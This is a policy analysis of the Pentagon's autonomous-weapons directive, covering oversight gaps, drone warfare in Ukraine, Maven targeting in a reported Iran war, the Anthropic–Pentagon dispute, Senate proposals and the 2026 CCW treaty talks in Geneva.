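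Ten projects are a small sample of the 378 that the department had reported by February 2026, and GAO cautioned against generalising from them, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) noted. All ten offices had taken at least one step on governance. The survey also ended in August 2025, before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy put more weight on speed, so its findings may be out of date.

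The director of the GAO review told NPR that the Responsible AI tenets come from a memo, not a formal department instruction. Programmes may well take the directive more seriously. But a council meant to resolve Responsible AI problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, which GAO linked to competing work, and the directive's senior review relies on officials who have even more competing work.

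### Drones in Ukraine

The fighting in Ukraine gives a good idea of how well the directive's distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons would work in a war with heavy jamming, although the directive does not bind Ukraine, which buys and uses drones under its own rules.

CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. Most of these drones depend on a continuous radio link and become useless when jamming, terrain or distance cuts it. Terminal guidance partly solves this. An operator flies the drone towards a target and marks it on a screen. Software then tracks the target and steers the drone for the last stretch, even without a signal. Some American weapons work this way too. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, could pursue a chosen target after losing contact with the operator.

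If the target is a lone tank in an open field, a person has plainly selected it. But suppose the tank drives behind some trees and two similar tanks come out. The software must choose one, and an operator who has lost the signal cannot correct the choice. A longer flight without contact, or a more crowded scene, leaves more of the selection to the software. The directive sets no limit on how long or how far a semi-autonomous weapon may steer itself.

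In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb sent quadcopter drones against airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final target groups. According to Just Security, the drones could adjust their course after losing the signal, and used computer vision to identify and prioritise targets. If the US military had done the same, it could have argued that the aircraft on a particular airfield were a "specific target group", which would make the drones semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review.

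Even specialists struggle to classify some of these weapons. Just Security writes that Russia's V2U drone, in use since February 2025, can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. The CSIS paper says in one place that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though the V2U comes closest. In another, it says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. A treaty that used the Pentagon's definitions would face the same problem, and states would have an incentive to choose whichever classification suited them.

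### Maven and the war in Iran

Maven, a Pentagon AI system dating from 2017, detects and identifies objects in images and video, and commanders use it to find targets. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the current version, the Maven Smart System, a permanent programme with its own place in the budget.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Palantir's Maven software helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that began in February. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. NOTUS reported that the military had labelled the school a military facility, apparently because of outdated data. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026).

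Whatever the cause, the senior review would probably not have applied, because Maven only proposes targets and people approve them. But 1,000 targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many people work on targets at once, so each decision could have taken longer than that, but the pace still raises doubts about how closely anyone could check each target.

One proposed remedy is to slow people down. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls for a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence and a waiver for commanders. Five seconds might stop someone from approving strikes by reflex, but it is not long enough to discover that a database is out of date.

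CSIS would instead broaden the definition of an autonomous weapon to include any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It argues that the lethal decision increasingly happens in the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and assigns drones to them. Under this definition, the directive would cover the whole chain from detection to strike. CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and wants the United States to experiment with autonomy sooner, so it does not intend the change to slow the military down.

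The argument is persuasive for future systems that order strikes by themselves. Without the broader definition, a military could avoid review by splitting an autonomous weapon into a simple missile and a network that orders the strikes. But the broader definition would not have required the three officials to review Maven, as its use in Iran has been described. People still approved the targets, so the system would have been semi-autonomous at most. It would have had to meet the directive's standards for testing, legal review and a clear interface, which could have been useful. To require senior approval as well, the Pentagon would have to drop the exemption for semi-autonomous systems, at least for software that generates targets at this scale.

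### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, over who may set limits on military AI. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful use" or be labeled a supply chain risk, a designation the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic refused, the Pentagon applied the label, and the company went to court.

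Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not rule out such weapons forever, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to use Claude in these ways, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Existing laws and policies already govern those decisions, and officials answer for them to an elected government. A commander also needs to know that a tool will stay available during a war. The CSIS paper similarly argues that the government should own the software that directs drones, partly to protect that software from the decisions of a company's chief executive.

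The directive matters here because "all lawful use" includes autonomous weapons. No US law bans them, so the main specific restraint is a policy that the Pentagon can waive or rewrite. Anthropic was in effect asking for a limit that the department could not remove by itself. But a contract is a poor substitute for a law, because it covers only one company's products, the company can change its terms, and the military can buy from a competitor. The Pentagon's objection to a private company making the rules is stronger than its suggestion that the existing rules settle the matter.

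### The Senate proposal

Congress could impose limits that neither the Pentagon nor a supplier could change alone. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules to its draft of the annual defence bill. The rules largely follow the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), a bill from two senior Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

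The draft would write the directive's review process into law. According to Arms Control Today, weapons would also need to let an operator supervise them, provide a way to intervene or stop an attack, include a fail-safe for manual control and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses in a central repository. The draft would ban using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but for conventional weapons it urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy.

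The law's supervision requirement could turn out to be its strictest part. The directive lets officials approve a weapon that nobody can stop after launch. Much would depend on how the Pentagon interpreted the requirement and whether Congress objected. Requiring an operator to supervise every weapon throughout an attack would rule out drones that hunt for targets after jamming has cut their link, but the military could still use them if designers only had to include the option of supervision.

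Michael Horowitz, the former official who oversaw the 2023 update, told NOTUS that Congress could usefully pass a law placing humans at the centre of decisions on force. He is less worried about changes to the directive, because he expects the military to want reliable weapons anyway. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, warned that any policy on this technology may be outdated within six months. That is a reason to keep technical test standards out of a statute, but a weaker reason to leave out a duty to keep records or report failures.

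The draft assigns much of the testing oversight to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The politics of the Iran war also affected the draft. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's defence bill in July because of the war, and that the House passed its own version a week later by 216 votes to 212. Congress was still considering safeguards for autonomous systems in late October, according to Price (2026) in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*.

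## The directive as a model in international talks

The United States has promoted the directive's ideas abroad more than the directive itself. In 2018 it described the Pentagon's procedures to the CCW. In 2023 it helped write draft articles for the Geneva talks and launched the Political Declaration, a non-binding statement on military AI that any government can endorse. In 2024 it presented both texts alongside the directive in a submission to the UN Secretary-General. It described the directive's senior review as an example of US practice, but neither the draft articles nor the declaration would require other states to hold one.

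### The 2023 draft articles

*Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which the United States wrote with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, covers much the same weapons as the directive and defines them in nearly the same words. Under the draft, states must not design an autonomous weapon to target civilians, to carry out attacks that would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm, or to carry out attacks for which its commanders and operators would not be responsible. States may develop other autonomous weapons only if users can anticipate and control the effects as the law requires. To that end, they should test the weapons, review their legality, and consider limits on targets, duration, area and scale.

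These bans add little, because armies could not lawfully use such weapons anyway. The last article confirms that the text creates no legal obligation. The word "invariably" also narrows its clause, which would not cover a weapon that caused excessive harm in nine attacks out of ten. Such a weapon would probably still fail the requirement on control.

The draft articles give more useful guidance than the directive on how to conduct an attack. They list factors a commander should consider, including how many civilians may be in the area while the weapon operates, how well it identifies lawful targets and how much danger its strikes pose to people nearby. Commanders may rely on autonomous functions only in good faith and with due diligence. Whether they meet that standard can depend on the weapon's expected performance, the alternatives and the urgency.

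But the articles omit the senior review, the directive's rule that a substantially modified weapon needs new approval, and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Poland joined a later revision, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists Estonia among the sponsors of a 2024 version. Some of the content then appeared in a text that every CCW member accepted, a set of "elements" for a future instrument that the CCW's expert group adopted on 4 September 2026. According to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. They also call for suitable limits on targets, duration and area, a way to deactivate the weapon where feasible, and measures against automation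 bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

The directive's definition of autonomous weapons may be its most influential part internationally, but the Red Cross and others use similar wording, so that influence can't be attributed to the Pentagon alone.

The United States also helped to weaken the same text. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and that the final version no longer mentioned design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Russia may have wanted some of these cuts more than the United States did. Still, the United States ended up supporting a text that was weaker in these respects than its own directive, which regulates design and development in detail, and the draft articles it had proposed in 2023, which called for "adequate reliability".

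### The Political Declaration

The U.S. Department of State's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) first appeared in February 2023. In that version, personnel were to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and states were to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The final version, issued in November with ten measures, dropped both provisions, and personnel now need only exercise "appropriate care".

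| | Directive | Draft articles | Final declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons | All military AI |
| Approval | Three named posts, at two stages | No separate item | "Senior officials" oversee high-consequence uses |
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Specific duties for commanders | "Appropriate care" |
| Legal review | Required | Listed as a measure during development | Given as one example of a suitable step |
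| Modified weapons | Substantial changes need new approval | No separate item | Monitoring of systems that keep learning |
| Bans | None | Weapons that could never be used lawfully | None |
| Force | Binds the Pentagon | Creates no obligation | Non-binding |

The declaration leaves out the directive's named approvers. This omission matters most, because a Pentagon project has to stop without their signatures. Under the declaration, a government could simply say that a general "oversees" its drones.

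The declaration applies to weapons and also, unlike the directive, to software that recommends targets, such as Maven. Breaking Defense (2023) described a US concern that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not address the dangers of faulty algorithms elsewhere in the military. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, similarly warned that states might be missing a chance to connect the weapons talks with wider discussions of military AI. But the declaration does not cover autonomous weapons that contain no AI.

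Support for the declaration grew quickly at first. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, counted 47 endorsing states in November 2023, and the Congressional Research Service reports 58 as of 27 November 2024. Neither Russia nor China is among them. Austria is, but it also leads the push for a treaty, so an endorsement doesn't mean a state considers the declaration sufficient.

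In *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty*, Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, ranked the commitments in the declaration's first version "among the weakest" that any state had proposed in the UN talks. The final version is even weaker on human judgment.

The declaration's standing under the Trump administration is unclear. When the Congressional Research Service updated its primer in March 2026, it still used the November 2024 count of endorsing countries, which suggests that Washington has not been trying hard to recruit more. The Pentagon's new emphasis on AI models free of usage restrictions also fits poorly with the declaration's focus on safeguards, but the administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn from the declaration.

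### The case for copying the directive

The directive already exists, which gives it an advantage over a treaty that has yet to be agreed. A defence ministry could issue its own version next month without waiting for 127 other governments. It could build the directive's reviews into its existing purchasing procedures and update the reviews as the technology changed.

Ministries would also have selfish reasons to do so. Horowitz pointed out that militaries want reliable weapons anyway, since an unreliable one may attack their own troops. This makes it easier to persuade other countries to adopt testing and training requirements than bans.

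Another argument for the directive as a model is that a review procedure needs no agreed definition of a forbidden weapon. States negotiating a ban have to agree on which weapons are illegal, and each will want its own to be legal. The directive needs definitions too, as the disputes over Russian and American drones show, but a mistake is less serious because a weapon wrongly exempted from senior review must still pass testing and legal review.

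This argument has weakened since 2023 because the expert group has now agreed on a description. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, says that for some states that oppose binding rules, insisting on a definition is "a red herring". The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, bans agents without listing them.

Supporters of the directive can also support narrower bans. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 version, has argued for rules against autonomous weapons that target people and for human control over nuclear weapons. Armies would give up less under a ban on targeting people than under a general ban. They need machine speed to stop missiles, and they have a reason to let drones hunt vehicles without an operator because jamming can cut the link, but they have less need for machines that pick out individual soldiers. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre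 also proposed confidence-building measures, including an agreement on how to handle incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea.

### The objections

A national policy binds only the country that adopts it. If the United States conducts two senior reviews and its enemy conducts none, the American procedure does not protect civilians from the enemy's drones. The United States can also change its policy at will, as the order to update the directive in 2026 showed. A state that had copied the 2023 text to match US practice might soon differ from it.

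Outsiders can't check compliance either, because the Pentagon keeps its reviews secret. Other governments could publish more. The declaration encourages them to release information on how they implement the declaration, but they decide what is appropriate to release.

The directive also relies on institutions that many states lack. The Pentagon has an independent test office, weapons lawyers, and separate officials for policy, research and purchasing who can disagree with one another. In a state with a small defence ministry, the same few people might request the weapon, test it and approve it. Such a state probably buys its drones from abroad and may not be able to inspect their software. It could pool testing with its allies or demand evidence from the seller, but that would be a different procedure from the Pentagon's.

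For these reasons, Stop Killer Robots and many governments want a treaty. Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that, by the campaign's count, 130 countries favour a binding instrument and more than 70 are ready to negotiate one.

Defenders of the directive can reply that a treaty may restrain little if the main military powers stay out, because CCW protocols bind only the states that join them. 日本時事新聞 argues that if Russia, China, North Korea and the United States rejected a protocol, Japan would accept limits while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated.

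Compliance would also be hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may run different software, and an army could install the forbidden version the night before an attack.

The reply is strong, but the directive has the same defects, since it does not bind Russia or China and nobody outside the US government can verify compliance with it. A treaty can also affect states that never join, by making a weapon harder to sell or to defend in public. That pressure has limits, as several European states left the landmine ban after deciding that they needed mines against Russia. The Future of Life Institute notes that rivals agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War, which is a fair answer to the claim that tensions are too high to negotiate. The point is weaker on verification, because the Soviet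 Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme after joining the convention.

### What Russia and China want

Russia has argued in its papers for the Geneva talks that existing law is enough and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It sees no need for a treaty or a moratorium. The United States agrees that existing law covers autonomous weapons, but it has at least proposed specific measures for testing, training and conducting attacks.

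China has taken a different approach. In a 2022 working paper it supported a binding ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features:

- they are lethal;
- they operate without human control throughout their mission;
- nobody can stop them once they start;
- they kill indiscriminately;
- they can learn and develop in ways that exceed human expectations.

If a weapon needs all five features to count as unacceptable, a ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want to buy. A drone that hunted soldiers along a trench would escape the ban if it had an off switch or could tell soldiers from civilians. China could therefore support a treaty and still build most of the weapons that campaigners want to prohibit. The US position is less attractive diplomatically but more informative, because the Pentagon has published its approval procedure and neither China nor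 Russia is known to have published an equivalent.

### The General Assembly votes

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution there. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A UN report on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
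| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | Completion of the expert group's elements, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2026 | Negotiations on an instrument within the CCW | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

In October 2026 Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus joined the United States in voting against, and China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞.

The US vote changed after President Trump returned to office, but the resolutions had also become more demanding. The Biden administration also opposed a treaty. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the United States, Japan and others blocked progress towards binding rules at the previous CCW Review Conference, and the US said in its 2024 submission that the time was not right for negotiations. The US position has still hardened, and a senior diplomat told Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia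 raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that this had happened over the previous six months. Two diplomats said Washington had formally approached at least six countries for support.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what the expert group should do next. The United States had proposed five more years of work on a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued in its working paper that states could adopt and update such a text faster, and that nobody had shown a need for new prohibitions.

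Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, by contrast, wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. A compromise proposal would have given negotiators until 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed the compromise early in the week.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference never formally adopted an agenda, and delegates negotiated informally instead. By Thursday evening they had put the key parts of the compromise in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Around 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly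 objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. the draft contained neither.

The conference told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its legal nature. The group will meet for ten days a year, report in 2028, and recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol. Under its previous mandate, the group only drew up elements for an instrument.

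Accounts differ on how much blame the United States deserves. Løvold, who writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes the United States and Russia as gradually weakening the text, but the objections he reports from the last night are Russian. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, also presents Russia as the main objector. Two EU diplomats quoted in the press said that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel all resisted binding rules. The final document names no objectors, so it does not resolve the disagreement.

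The firmest evidence is the US working paper, which shows that Washington opposed a binding treaty before the conference began, whatever its delegates said in the closed sessions. Russia went further and rejected even the word "negotiate". The United States got neither the five years nor the commitment to a non-binding text that it wanted, but it kept the power to veto a binding text in 2028.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s after the CCW produced only limited rules on mines. Treaty supporters could write the prohibitions that Russia refused to discuss, but Russia and the United States would almost certainly not sign. Inside the CCW, the expert group now has to specify how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The 2023 draft articles are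 already an attempt to do this, so the United States has a text ready to propose when the group meets on 1 March 2027.
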